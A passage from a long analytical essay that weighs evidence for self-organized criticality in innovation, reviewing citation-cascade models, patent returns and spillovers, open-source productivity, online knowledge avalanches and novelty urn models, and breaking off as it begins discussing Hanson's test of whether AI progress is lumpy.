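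Wilting and Priesemann used their method to estimate R directly from recordings of rats, cats and monkeys. They found an R slightly below 1, with activity that lingers for hundreds of milliseconds. Tian and colleagues use the term quasi-criticality for systems that stay close to a critical point without reaching it, for example because they constantly receive stimuli. Quasi-criticality may well describe the brain, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a measured R of 0.98 no longer counts against it. Neuroscientists can at least repeat their experiments and disturb the tissue, which nobody can do with the history of technology.

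### A checklist for studies of innovation

1. Check what the sizes measure. The 3/2 law applies to the number of events in a cascade, so it says nothing about the revenue or popularity of a single invention.
2. Look for a maximum-likelihood fit, a comparison with the lognormal and with a power law that has a cutoff, and the number of events above the lower bound.
3. Calculate whether measured rates of growth and stopping would produce the same exponent without a critical point.
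4. Look for a shared cause, such as funding or cheaper computers. One useful control is to shuffle the links between inventions while keeping their dates. Clustering that remains is not evidence of triggering.
5. Compare the size and duration exponents with the growth of average size, and compare the cutoff in small and large fields.
6. Prefer a direct estimate of R that allows for both missing events and a changing seeding rate.
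7. For a claim of self-organization, look for evidence that R returns to 1 after something disturbs it.

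## Evidence from citations

Scientists list the earlier papers they use, and databases have collected these reference lists for decades. Researchers can read the lists as cascades in two ways. In the first, the events are papers, and a paper triggers the later papers that build on it. In the second, the events are citations of one particular paper, and a citation triggers another when a scientist finds the paper in someone else's reference list. Only the first is a cascade of ideas, but the most detailed measurements are of the second, which is much easier to trace.

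### Misprints as tracers

Simkin and Roychowdhury traced copied citations through their misprints. By late 2002, a 1973 paper by the physicists Michael Kosterlitz and David Thouless had 4,301 citations, of which 196 gave a wrong volume, page or year. These 196 citations contained only 45 different mistakes, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Independent errors would rarely coincide this often, so most of the scientists who made them must have copied the reference from another paper.

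Each original mistake is a seed, and each repetition is a triggered event. The 45 cascades have an average size of 4.4. Since the average size is 1/(1 − R), R is about 0.77. From twelve well-known papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that scientists copy 70–90% of their citations, which corresponds to an R between 0.7 and 0.9. One of the twelve is the 1987 sandpile paper by Bak and colleagues. Citations to it contain 33 misprints, 14 of them distinct, which implies a lower R of about 0.6.

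Few records show the cause of an event so directly, but a copied page number doesn't prove that the scientist had not read the paper, or would not have cited it anyway. The database also introduces errors. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 misprinted citations against the original articles, 16 were correct there.

### Citing as a branching process

In *A mathematical theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury model scientists who copy references from other papers. The scientists publish the same number of papers every year. They pick a tenth of their references at random from the previous year's papers and copy the rest at random from those papers' reference lists, so an older paper that nobody cited in the previous year is never cited again. Because the total number of references stays the same and nine tenths are copies, each reference leads on average to 0.9 references in the following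 year. R is therefore 0.9, and a generation lasts one year.

If each paper has 30 references, the average paper receives three citations in its first year. Each of these starts a cascade that averages ten citations, for an average total of 30. But about 5% of papers are never cited, and about 2% receive more than 200 citations, even though all papers in the model are equally good.

Simkin and Roychowdhury compare such papers to identical grains falling on a sandpile. One paper goes unnoticed while another, "identical in merit", becomes famous. They add that this could explain the success of the literature on self-organized criticality. Chance can also make a simulated paper popular after ten years of neglect, and some real papers show the same pattern.

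The comparison covers how avalanches spread but not how a pile reaches its critical slope, because R in this model reflects a citing habit. If 15% of references went to the previous year's papers instead of 10%, R would be 0.85. Growth of the literature raises R, because it gives scientists more opportunities to copy each reference. With 5% more references every year, R becomes 0.9 × 1.05, or 0.945. With about 11% more, it would reach 1, and nothing in this version of the model would lower it again.

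Chance alone also fails to explain the most highly cited papers. The model's citation counts cut off near 200 at R = 0.9 and near 660 at R = 0.945, but real counts follow a power law into the thousands. An earlier version of the model, based on copying alone, correctly predicted that 44 of about 18,500 papers in *Physical Review D* would have at least 500 citations. But in that version the oldest papers collect the most citations, and papers of the same age differ too little. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that papers must also differ in how readily scientists cite them. Chance can give equally good papers very different citation counts, but it doesn't follow that the most famous papers are no better than the rest.

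### Competition for references

Their revised model gives each paper a fitness, which is the probability that a scientist who considers the paper will cite it. A paper's R is then 0.9 times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of the papers on current reference lists.

This creates a feedback similar to the sandpile's. If the fittest papers had an R above 1, they would take up a growing share of the available references. The average fitness of the papers on reference lists would rise, which would lower R for every paper. When fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fittest papers settle at an R of about 0.998, while papers with a tenth of that fitness have an R of about 0.1.

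Simkin and Roychowdhury note the similarity to self-organized criticality. This argument is better than the one about identical grains because the feedback follows from the limited length of reference lists, and nobody has to tune it. But the feedback brings only the fittest papers close to the critical point, and the average R is still 0.9.

The result is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. If references grow by 5% a year, about one paper in 20 has an R above 1, and one in 400 is cited forever. Simkin and Roychowdhury are unsure whether such papers exist or are an artifact of the model. They show that the problem can disappear if scientists read only a fifth of the papers they cite, because a paper's quality cannot influence people who haven't read it.

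### Runaway papers

In *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, Golosovsky and Solomon (2012) counted the citations that 418,438 physics papers from 1980–1989 had received by July 2008. A lognormal distribution fits only the papers with fewer than 400 citations. A power law with a density exponent of 3.15 fits 99.955% of the papers, all but the 190 with more than 1,000 citations. Those 190 have more citations than the power law predicts, and the gap widens as the number of citations grows.

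Neither result matches a critical branching process with a single R. At the critical exponent of 1.5, papers with 1,000 citations would be about 32 times rarer than papers with 100, but at 3.15 they are more than a thousand times rarer. A paper's total combines several cascades, one for each seed, but adding a few cascades does not change the exponent of the tail. Differences in fitness can raise the exponent, so branching remains possible. The excess of highly cited papers is harder to reconcile with an R slightly below 1, which should produce a cutoff and therefore too few of them.

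Golosovsky and Solomon then compared the 89 papers from 1984 that had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. By 2008 the papers' citation totals ranged from 40, for a simulation study of disordered magnets, to 2,254, for a method of modelling metals atom by atom.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for such a wide range. Suppose a paper received ten citations in 1986. At R = 0.9 it would gain about 90 more on average, with a standard deviation of 95, but the most successful paper gained over 2,200. Even at R = 0.945, the chance that any of the 89 papers would gain that many is less than one in ten. Each paper's citations also fluctuated little from year to year compared with the differences between papers, so the papers must have differed in some lasting way.

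Golosovsky and Solomon think citations have memory, meaning that a paper's recent citations lead to further ones. They measured the correlation between one year's citations and the next year's among papers with the same number of citations so far. It is weak for moderately cited papers but exceeds 0.9 for papers with more than 1,000 citations.

However, the same correlation can arise without any triggering. Suppose that each paper with k citations so far has its own steady citation rate, and that these rates have a mean of k/15 citations a year and a standard deviation of k/30. The lasting differences between papers then have a variance of (k/30)², and the random variation within each year has a variance of k/15. The correlation between consecutive years is the first variance divided by the sum of the two, which simplifies to k/(k + 60). Golosovsky and Solomon (2012) fitted almost the same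 formula, (k + 3)/(k + 60), to their measurements in *Stochastic dynamic model of a growing network based on self-exciting point process*. The correlation could therefore arise just because some papers age more slowly than others.

### Papers that outlive the rest

Golosovsky and Solomon (2013), in *The transition towards immortality*, estimate a citation lifetime of 6–10 years for the great majority of the 40,195 physics papers from 1984. They suggest that a research group discovers a paper soon after publication, and its doctoral students reuse the reference for one or two student generations. A small fraction of papers spread from one group to another, and this cycle starts again in each new group. Above about 600 citations, the lifetime becomes practically unlimited, and yearly citations are still rising 25 years after publication.

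In *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers* (2014), Golosovsky and Solomon propose a mechanism. They call a citation indirect if the citing paper also cites another paper that cites the original, because the author could have found the original there. About 65% of references are indirect, so in a literature of constant size the average R would be about 0.65. This is well below the 0.9 of the copying model, mainly because the two approaches count different citations as seeds:

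| Method | What counts as a seed | R | Average cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misprints | A new misprint | 0.7–0.9 | 3–10 |
| Copying model | A citation of a paper from the previous year | 0.9 | 10 |
| Copying model with 5% growth | The same | 0.945 | 18 |
| Indirect citations | A reference that is missing from the lists of the other papers cited | 0.65 | 3 |

R also rises as a paper gains citations. A new paper that cites two papers citing the original is about four times as likely to cite the original itself as one that cites only one such paper, and a new paper that cites three is about nine times as likely. This overlap is more common for popular papers. Measurements by Golosovsky and Solomon imply that R is about 0.28 for a paper with a single citation and reaches 1 at about 600 citations, where lifetimes become unlimited.

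Self-organized criticality needs large cascades to lower R, but here they raise it, so a paper that gets ahead, even by luck, moves closer to a runaway. Most papers are well below the critical point and a few pass it, but nothing holds them near it. Golosovsky and Solomon expect an outside limit to stop even the runaways eventually, because scientists stop citing the source of an idea once it becomes common knowledge.

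They also found that the power law is temporary. On logarithmic axes, the tail of the distribution bends downwards in the first years after publication, then looks straight, and bends upwards much later. By their account, papers with fewer than 50–70 citations stop gaining citations after 10–15 years, while the roughly 10% that pass this level keep gaining them. A critical steady state should produce the same distribution year after year.

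The claim of unlimited lifetimes needs some caution. Golosovsky and Solomon grouped papers by their total citations after 25 years. A paper that people keep citing will end up with a high total, so some link between lifetime and total would appear even without a threshold. The physics literature was also growing by about 3% a year, so a paper with a constant share of all citations would have doubled its yearly count in about 22 years. A fairer test would group papers by their early citations and follow each one's share of all citations.

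### Sudden changes between journals

The strongest claim for self-organized criticality in science as a whole comes from data on citations between journals. In *Discontinuities in Citation Relations among Journals*, Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018) counted how often each journal cited every other journal in each year from 1994 to 2016. The number of journals grew from 5,765 to 11,487 in that time. After averaging over three years and removing weak links, they had 844,476 links for 2016.

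They looked for discontinuities with a measure from information theory. Let p, p′ and q be a link's share of all citations in three successive years. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

I(q:p) = Σ q log₂(q/p),

measures in bits how far the last year departs from a forecast based on the first. The measure of discontinuity compares this direct step with two shorter steps through the middle year:

U = I(q:p′) + I(p′:p) − I(q:p).

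When U is negative, the two short steps add up to less than the direct step. Leydesdorff and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle year made the link's earlier history irrelevant.

For a single link, the formula simplifies to

U = (p′ − q) log₂(p′/p),

which is negative whenever the share moves in the same direction twice. A link whose share goes from 10 to 20 to 40 per million counts as a discontinuity, while one that goes from 10 to 20 and back to 10 does not. The measure therefore detects sustained trends rather than sudden breaks, which may be why 57% of links qualify in an average year.

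Most values are tiny, but the 10,000 largest discontinuities form a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, in 2016 and the other years. Leydesdorff and colleagues interpret this as self-organized criticality, in which new manuscripts arrive like grains of sand and occasionally one sets off an avalanche that rearranges the links among journals in a specialty. In their example, renewable energy research was connected mainly to journals on biomass in 2010, but by 2016 it had shifted towards construction, pollution and electrical power. The cluster contained 72 journals in 2010 and 85 in 2016, with only 23 in common.

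They contrast this with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, in which long periods of normal science alternate with revolutions that replace a field's basic assumptions. In the sandpile picture, changes of all sizes happen all the time, each within its own specialty, rather than in separate phases. A revolution starts in the same way as a minor adjustment, and the size of a change depends more on the state of the field than on the quality of the manuscript that started it.

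The power law is weak evidence for this idea. Leydesdorff and colleagues acknowledge that a lognormal distribution fits equally well. Their line has a slope of about 0.7 on a rank plot, which corresponds to a density exponent of about 2.4, not 1.5. The 10,000 largest positive values, which are not discontinuities, also follow a power law.

A simpler explanation is that some links are much larger than others. For the same percentage changes, U is proportional to a link's share of citations, so a link with 100 times the share has a U 100 times larger. If link sizes have a heavy tail, U will have one too, even if no change triggers another.

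The values also describe single links, not cascades. Leydesdorff and colleagues come closer to measuring cascades by connecting all the links with large discontinuities in 2016. Of the 1,633 journals, 1,532 form a single cluster, and the other 101 form 40 small ones. That looks like one system-wide group and some fragments rather than a range of local avalanches. However, the large cluster includes multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and the result depends on a threshold that Leydesdorff and colleagues call arbitrary. Nobody has yet traced which changes caused which, or tested whether the system returns to a critical state after a disturbance such as the arrival of very large online journals. Without the timing of related changes, the data cannot be used to choose between the sandpile model and Kuhn's account either.

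### Newer accounts

Golosovsky (2020), in *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, gives triggering a smaller role. The study compares the 40,195 physics papers from 1984 with 6,313 papers in mathematics and 3,043 in economics. Six years after publication, the three citation distributions coincide when each paper's count is divided by the average for its subject. Golosovsky attributes this to fitness, defined as a paper's appeal to readers who find it directly. Fitness is approximately lognormal in all three subjects, with almost the same spread. Each standard deviation above the median roughly triples a paper's appeal.

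The distributions separate only later, mainly among the most cited papers, where indirect citations spread at different speeds in different subjects. On this account, most of the inequality between papers exists from publication, and triggering matters mainly for runaway papers. But Golosovsky estimated fitness from early citations, which may already reflect the fame of the authors or the journal as well as the appeal of the work.

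Golosovsky suggests that self-organized criticality might explain the distribution of papers' fitness. Fitness has a power-law tail with an exponent of 3.5, which could reflect the hierarchy of research teams and institutions. Weak papers are rarer than a power law would predict, perhaps because editors reject them. Golosovsky calls this part of the argument "hand-waving" and does not test it.

Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2023), in *Do Successful Researchers Reach the Self-Organized Critical Point?*, look for criticality in individual careers. They use two measures of how unequally citations are distributed among a researcher's papers. The Gini index, g, is 0 if all papers have the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper has them all. The Kolkata index, k, is the share of citations that goes to the top 1 − k of papers, so k = 0.8 means the top 20% of papers receive 80% of the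 citations. In sandpile simulations, the two indices become equal at about 0.84 just before the critical point. Ghosh and Chakrabarti calculated both for thirty researchers in moving five-year windows and found that the indices often meet at about 0.82 for the most successful researchers.

Ghosh and Chakrabarti count 19 clear cases among 27 eminent researchers, while three lower-ranked researchers never reached the mark. The exceptions among the eminent researchers include the Nobel laureates Brian Josephson and Joachim Frank, and Ghosh and Chakrabarti accept that these may point to shortcomings in the method.

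A more basic problem is that the indices can meet without any criticality. For a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has standard deviation σ,

k = Φ(σ/2) and g = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These are equal at σ ≈ 1.98, where both are 0.84. A researcher whose papers simply differed enough in appeal would therefore pass the test, even if no citation had ever triggered another. The study shows that successful researchers often have a few papers with far more citations than the rest, but it does not measure R.

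### Ideas or attention

Even a perfect model of citing might reveal little about how ideas lead to one another. When a scientist copies a reference, the original paper receives more attention, but the copying need not produce a new idea. Simkin and Roychowdhury mention a study of an online archive in which how often people read a paper explained only about 20% of the variation in its citations. Golosovsky similarly distinguishes a paper's fitness, which attracts direct citations, from its fame, which indirect citations reflect.

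Citations can also undercount the most productive ideas. Hardly anyone who uses Euler's gamma function, a basic tool of mathematics, cites Euler's original paper, although Simkin and Roychowdhury think it very likely that more papers mention the function every year. Other ideas do get cited in the research they help produce. Many citations of the method for modelling metals probably come from research that needed it, so the method may have made those papers possible.

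Another option is to treat papers as the events and use their reference lists to identify their parents. A paper has dozens of references, so someone has to decide how to divide the credit among them. If each paper divides one unit of credit equally among the papers it cites, the total credit equals the number of citing papers. In a literature of constant size, the average paper then receives one unit, so R is exactly 1 by construction. In a growing literature, R is above 1. Neither value would show that science is critical, because the method assumes that every paper with references has parents and that its references include all of them.

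Papers also compete for attention because reference lists have limited length, and in the copying model this competition keeps the fittest papers near R = 1. The number of discoveries that an earlier discovery makes possible has no such limit, so even if citations did organize themselves to a critical point, the production of ideas would need its own restoring feedback to do the same. Measuring R for ideas would require knowing which papers scientists could not have written without a particular earlier one, and reference lists do not record that.

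## Evidence from inventions, software and online knowledge

Patents, software changes and answers on technical websites are closer to inventions than citations between papers are. They are dated, and some have prices or links to earlier work. Researchers have used them to study how unequal innovations are, whether they cluster in time, and whether progress in one field increases progress in another.

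### What patents are worth

Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, measured the size of patented inventions by the number of citations from later patents and by financial return. The citation counts came from large European and US patent office data sets and a narrower one on CT scanners. The data on financial returns came from values reported by patent holders in Dutch and British surveys, and from Harvard University's licence revenues.

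Overall, the distributions look roughly lognormal, but Silverberg and Verspagen argue that the tails are fatter than that. They estimated the tail index, which is another name for the cumulative exponent:

| Measure | Tail index | Density exponent | Values ten times larger are rarer by a factor of | Mean of a pure power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent citations | 3–5 | 4–6 | 1,000–100,000 | Finite |
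| Financial returns | 0.6–1 | 1.6–2 | 4–10 | Infinite |
| Critical cascades, for comparison | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Infinite |

In an earlier version, Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) estimated the index for returns at about 0.7. With that index, the average return among 10,000 patents would typically be 2.7 times the average among 1,000, because a larger sample is likely to include a more extreme success. The total would be about three times the largest single return, however many patents were included. Past averages are therefore a poor guide to future ones unless the cutoff lies within the data.

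The exponent for returns is close to 3/2, the value expected for critical cascades. Citations have a much thinner tail, but this does not rule out critical cascades, because citations count only a patent's direct successors. If a patent's return reflected everything that eventually followed from it, we would expect roughly the difference between returns and citations shown in the table, and a mixture of R values could raise the exponent for returns towards 2.

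However, there is little reason to think returns work this way. A drug for a common disease can earn billions without leading to any other invention, while the owner of a patent that led to many others may earn nothing from the much later ones. One could test the idea by counting the patents that descend from each patent over several generations and comparing the totals with its return. Until someone does, the returns are evidence of heavy tails but not evidence that inventions trigger one another.

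### Whether basic innovations cluster in time

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that a radical innovation can set off a swarm of imitations and improvements. Later economists turned this into a different hypothesis, that radical innovations arrive in clusters about fifty years apart. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, points out that Schumpeter never claimed this, although many studies have tried to test it as his hypothesis.

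Silverberg and Verspagen tested whether basic innovations cluster in time in *Breaking the waves*, using a series merged from two existing lists. The series covers 1764 to 1976, with between zero and eight innovations a year. If innovations arrived independently at a steady rate, the yearly counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Clustering would increase the variance, but so would a rising rate, so the test has to allow for a trend. Even after allowing for a curved trend, the counts varied more than a Poisson distribution predicts. A negative binomial model, in which each year's rate also varies at random, fitted significantly better.

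Basic innovations therefore cluster, but only in a weak sense. Tests found no regular cycles, and a year with many innovations did not make the following years more productive, so Silverberg concludes that the clustering is purely random and not due to "knock-on" effects. This is direct evidence against basic innovations triggering one another within a few years.

It is weaker evidence about innovation in general. Suppose innovations of all kinds have an R of 0.9 and each generation takes a year. If we counted only a random 1% of them, as in the simulation by Wilting and Priesemann, the correlation between neighbouring years would be only about 0.05, less than the statistical error for a series of 213 years. If basic innovations are rare members of long chains of smaller ones, the test could easily miss the chains. But such a small sample would also show almost no excess variance, so the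 clustering in the real data would still need another explanation, perhaps wars or economic conditions that affected many inventors in the same year.

De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, used the same series and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They tried 66 cycle lengths and put the five that fitted best into one model. The 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant in that model, and the significance of the other three is exaggerated because the calculation ignores the 61 lengths they discarded. Before 1850, the low points of the combined cycle match those of the long economic wave, but from 1883 its high points match the wave's low points. Random clustering seems a better explanation than regular cycles.

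Silverberg (2005) explains in *When is a Wave a Wave?* why researchers keep finding long cycles. In data where slower fluctuations are always stronger, the most prominent cycle tends to be about half as long as the record. A century of economic statistics therefore tends to show a cycle of about 50 years, and five centuries of political history tend to show a much longer one.

Silverberg thinks self-organized criticality or percolation would explain such data better than cycles. But the main evidence in that paper is political, such as an index of the concentration of sea power since the 1490s. The strength of the index's fluctuations is proportional to frequency to the power −1.83. An ordinary random walk, which has no critical point, gives a similar exponent of −2. For innovations, self-organized criticality would also require the knock-on effects that the earlier test failed to find.

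Even a real cluster of innovations might not produce a visible burst in the economy. Silverberg describes earlier work with Doris Lehnert in which innovation predicted productivity growth well, but only with a lag of 20 to 30 years, because new technologies take decades to spread.

### Spillovers between fields

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) looked for signs that patenting in one whole field triggers patenting in another. In *Innovation network*, they used the citations of 1.8 million US patents to map which technology classes built on which others between 1975 and 1994. They combined this map with the growth of patenting in "upstream" classes to predict patenting after 1995 in the "downstream" classes that built on them. VoxEU's summary, also titled *Innovation network*, reports that 10% more predicted patenting went with 8–9% more actual patenting.

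This figure compares percentages, whereas R is based on counts of events, so it can't be read directly as an R of 0.8 to 0.9. Suppose a downstream field produces 1,000 patents a year, and 10% more patenting upstream raises this by 8.5%, or 85 patents. If the upstream fields also produce 1,000 patents a year, 100 extra upstream patents lead to those 85, or 0.85 each. If they produce 10,000, the same 85 come from 1,000 extra patents, or 0.085 each.

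Under stronger assumptions, the two numbers would agree. If a 10% rise in all fields at once caused a rise of 8.5% in the next period, which then caused a rise of 7.2%, R for the whole system would be 0.85. But Acemoglu and colleagues compared fields with one another, which can't show what happens when all fields grow together and compete for the same researchers. Linked fields may also grow because of a shared cause, such as cheaper computers, that reaches some of them sooner. The study makes it plausible that inventions in one field trigger inventions in others, and is compatible with an R somewhat below 1, but it does not measure R.

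The direction of the links also matters. One-way spillovers make cascades larger, but fields that are each below the critical point can reach it together only if the links form a loop. Suppose each patent in chemistry triggers an average of 0.6 further patents in chemistry and 0.4 in medicine, while each patent in medicine triggers 0.6 in medicine. If medical patents also trigger 0.4 in chemistry, every patent triggers one other on average and the two fields together are critical, although either field alone would seem to have an R of 0.6. If medical patents trigger nothing in chemistry, every cascade soon dies out, and one that starts in chemistry averages only five patents.

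According to VoxEU, knowledge in the patent network flows asymmetrically, from upstream fields to downstream ones. This asymmetry weakens loops but does not rule them out. *Technology networks* reports such loops in a growing group of patent classes that reinforced one another. Classes in this group averaged about twice as many patent applications as other classes at the start of the period and ten times as many by 2011, while applications in the other classes stayed roughly flat.

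A higher R inside the loops would explain this. The causation could also run the other way, since a class with more patents has more chances to form links and so to join a loop.

*Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020) finds that including links between fields substantially improves forecasts of patenting growth compared with standard methods that use only past trends. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) measures links by comparing the text of 6.5 million patent abstracts in 128 sectors instead of using citations, because changes in patent law and examination affect citations. Neither method shows which individual inventions made others possible.

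### The dispute over open-source software

Open-source projects publicly record every change to a program and who made it. In *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (2014), Didier Sornette, Thomas Maillart and Giuseppe Ghezzi found that output rises faster than the number of active developers. In a typical project, output grew as the 4/3 power of that number, so twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as much. The exponent varied across projects, from slightly below 1 up to 3.

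They explained this with a cascade model in which one contribution prompts others, and argued that a group must work at or near its critical point to be this productive. They also reported that the exponents for the distributions of directly triggered contributions and of whole cascades were related as critical branching predicts when triggering has infinite variance.

Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer reached the opposite conclusion about productivity in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016). They studied 58 projects with more than 580,000 changes by over 30,000 developers and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. The fall seemed to depend on how quickly the network of people editing the same files grew, which suggests that larger teams spend more effort on coordination.

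Both patterns could occur in the same project. In a team of 100, for example, 10 people might make 20 changes in a quiet week and 20 people might make 50 in a busy one. Output more than doubles when the number of active people doubles, but recruiting another 100 members might not have the same effect. A release deadline could also produce the busy week without any contribution triggering another.

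Output can also grow faster than the number of developers without R being close to 1. Suppose each active developer starts one cascade, so that total output is the number of developers divided by 1 − R. If doubling the group raises R from 0.5 to 0.6, output rises 2.5-fold. If the group grows 64-fold, R only has to rise from 0 to 0.75 for output to follow the 4/3 law. Very unequal contributions can have the same effect without any triggering, because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptionally large contribution.

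The finding by Scholtes and colleagues weakens the claim that large teams gain from cascades. It does not rule out that one change triggers others, since the effort of coordinating a large team could outweigh the benefits of triggering. Settling the question would require tracing which changes prompted which others, and accounting for deadlines and other shared causes.

### Avalanches on a mathematics website

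In *The mechanisms of self-organised criticality in social processes of knowledge creation*, Tadić, Mitrović Dankulov and Melnik (2017) make the most explicit claim of self-organized criticality in online knowledge. They studied a question-and-answer site for mathematics, where 13,045 users posted 21,998 questions and 179,537 answers in the first 15 months. They divided time into ten-minute intervals, defined an avalanche as a period of activity between two silences, and measured its size by the number of posts.

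The size exponents ranged from 1.33 to 1.93 across the real data and simulations with different kinds of users. The frequency of long avalanches fell with duration T as T^(−2), as it does in critical cascades. Tadić and colleagues say that criticality "might occur" on the site through self-tuning, driven by new users and the knowledge they bring.

But the site averaged about three posts per interval, so a single avalanche can easily contain many unrelated discussions. The posting rate also rose as the site grew, and presumably varied with the time of day. A varying rate can produce the same T^(−2) law even when no event triggers another, as in the earlier example of laboratories that share a source of funding.

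The simulations also suggest that the avalanches are better evidence of when people post than of how one idea leads to another. In most simulations, users could respond only to questions that matched their expertise. When Tadić and colleagues removed this rule, the distribution of avalanche sizes was still close to that of the real data. They conclude that clustering comes mainly from general social behaviour and the arrival of new users, while expertise affects the exponents and the shape of large avalanches.

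If every question is a seed and every answer a triggered event, 89% of posts are triggered, which gives a rough estimate of 0.89 for R. The true value would be higher if some questions grew out of earlier answers. Either way, this is R for posts, and most answers settle a question without opening a new line of research.

Tadić and colleagues also measured something closer to invention by counting new combinations of the subject labels on questions. A new combination appeared roughly once every 32 posts. In simulations where every user knew only one subject, the users split into isolated communities and no combinations arose. One user who knew several subjects was enough for combinations to start appearing.

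The site also has a plausible feedback that could return R to 1. Discussion of a question stops once the available experts have answered it, and can resume when someone with new expertise arrives. Research opportunities could run out in a similar way, which would hold R down. By contrast, the same physicists had earlier found that angry comments on blogs could lead to avalanches above the critical point. But nobody has tested whether the mathematics site returns to R = 1 after a disturbance.

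### Runs of new and repeated items

Another way to look for bursts is to ignore the timing of events and record only their order. In the sequence A, A, B, C, A, B, D, the first appearance of each letter is a novelty and the rest are repeats. B and C form a run of two novelties, followed by a gap of two repeats.

Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025), in *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, applied this method to seven data sets. Two come from 14 million actions on GitHub, a site for shared software projects, with one listing the users and the other the projects. Two list Twitter users and hashtags, one lists songs played on a music site, and two consist of the words in Wikipedia pages and English books. Runs of novelties were short in all seven, and their lengths varied only about tenfold. The gaps varied much more, and their distribution fell off almost exponentially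 on GitHub and Twitter but had a heavy tail in the books and Wikipedia.

Santoro and colleagues compared the data with a model that draws coloured balls from an urn. After each draw, extra balls of the same colour go into the urn, so popular items become more popular. If the colour is new to the sequence, several balls of colours never seen before go in too, because each novelty makes others possible. If the urn starts with N₀ balls, ρ is the number added per draw and ν is the net number of unseen colours added per novelty, the chance that draw t is a novelty is

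p = (1 + ρt/N₀)^(ν/ρ − 1).

For GitHub projects, the fitted values are ν = 22, ρ = 29 and N₀ = 14,640. After 13.7 million actions, p is about 8.5%, so roughly one action in twelve involves a project that has not appeared before. Fewer than 1% of runs of novelties would then reach a length of three. The model reproduced the gaps on GitHub and Twitter very well, although its parameters came only from the growth in the number of distinct items.

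Novelties in these models can still lead to further novelties. In the model for GitHub projects, each novelty adds 23 unseen colours, and all of them would eventually be drawn if the process went on forever. R would then be 23, far above the critical point, yet there is no runaway growth, because the new colours compete with a growing mass of old ones. A late novelty leads to one other, on average, only after the whole record has grown about 3.5-fold. Generations therefore keep getting longer, and novelties make up a falling share of all draws. A large R leads to a runaway only if the time between generations does not grow in this way.

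The heavy tails in the texts also have a simpler explanation than criticality. The model fits single Wikipedia pages well, and the heavy tail appeared when Santoro and colleagues joined many simulated pages end to end. Each new page brings a new topic and a batch of new words, followed by a long stretch of familiar ones. The same procedure reproduced the tail for books, but it did not reproduce an additional power law among their short gaps.

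The urn model is another system that passes the tests of a common shape and a growing cutoff without having a critical point. In the model and in all seven data sets, gap distributions from records of different lengths had the same shape after rescaling. For GitHub projects, the model predicts that the longest gaps grow by a factor of about 1.7 when the record is ten times longer.

The records have serious limits as evidence about invention. The GitHub data cover only January 2015, so an old project counts as a novelty the first time someone interacts with it that month. The method also uses only the order of events, so it could not detect a burst in which new and repeated items increased together, such as a week in which all activity tripled.

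### Large jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked directly for the largest jumps in nearly forty technological trends. Katja Grace describes the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The group expressed each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Ten events clearly produced a jump of more than a century on at least one measure. They include the first nuclear weapons, a ceramic superconductor that works at much higher temperatures than earlier materials, the George Washington Bridge and the steamship *Great Eastern*. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

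Large jumps therefore do happen, but we cannot estimate how often from these numbers, because the group deliberately looked for trends that might contain them. Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look larger in slow trends. A 50% improvement is equivalent to 41 years of progress at 1% a year, but only about two years at 20%.

The jumps also had different causes. Nuclear weapons depended on a series of discoveries in physics and used a new source of energy, while the bridge and the steamship were large partly because someone decided to pay for a much larger structure than before. A decision to build something larger can produce a jump without a cascade of ideas. Even a jump that depends on discoveries could come from one final discovery connecting many earlier ones, as in the percolation model. The survey is good evidence that progress can be abrupt, but it provides little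 evidence about R.

### Comparing the records

Innovation is very uneven in all of these records, and several of them suggest that new things make further new things possible. The evidence is mixed on whether this triggering produces bursts. Patenting in one field predicts later patenting in linked fields, but a year with many basic innovations does not predict another such year. Both could be true if triggering works mainly through the many small inventions that a list of basic innovations leaves out. Or linked fields might respond to the same outside causes rather than triggering one another. Checking whether basic innovations tend to follow unusual growth in the fields they build on could help compare these explanations.

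The heavy-tailed returns on patents are compatible with the short runs of novelties on GitHub. The length of a run is the number of new items that appear in a row, and any one of them could be worth more than all the others together.

The conflict between the mathematics site and GitHub is more informative. Avalanches on the mathematics site follow a power law in clock time, while gaps on GitHub are nearly exponential when measured in actions. If the avalanches came only from changes in how many people were online, they should disappear when time is measured in posts. If new combinations of subjects still came in bursts on that scale, that would be much better evidence that ideas trigger one another. The mathematics site already has the timestamps and subject labels needed for this comparison.

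## Evidence from the record of AI progress

None of the records discussed so far covers AI alone, and AI may progress more evenly or less evenly than other fields. Researchers have looked for unevenness in citations to AI papers, the value of individual algorithms, how models descend from one another, and overall test scores. The theorems that AI proved in late 2026 are another case.

### Hanson's citation test

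In 2018, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a test on his blog, Overcoming Bias, of whether AI progress is "lumpy", meaning that it comes in unusually few, unusually large steps. Large steps should attract many citations, so if AI progress is lumpy, citations should be spread more unequally in machine learning than in other fields. Hanson expected to find little difference.

Hanson was partly responding to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned to play Go without studying human games. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had treated it as evidence that AI can advance suddenly. Hanson replied that if we already expect some large advances, seeing one should hardly change our view of how their sizes are distributed, just as one big earthquake should hardly change a seismologist's estimates, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

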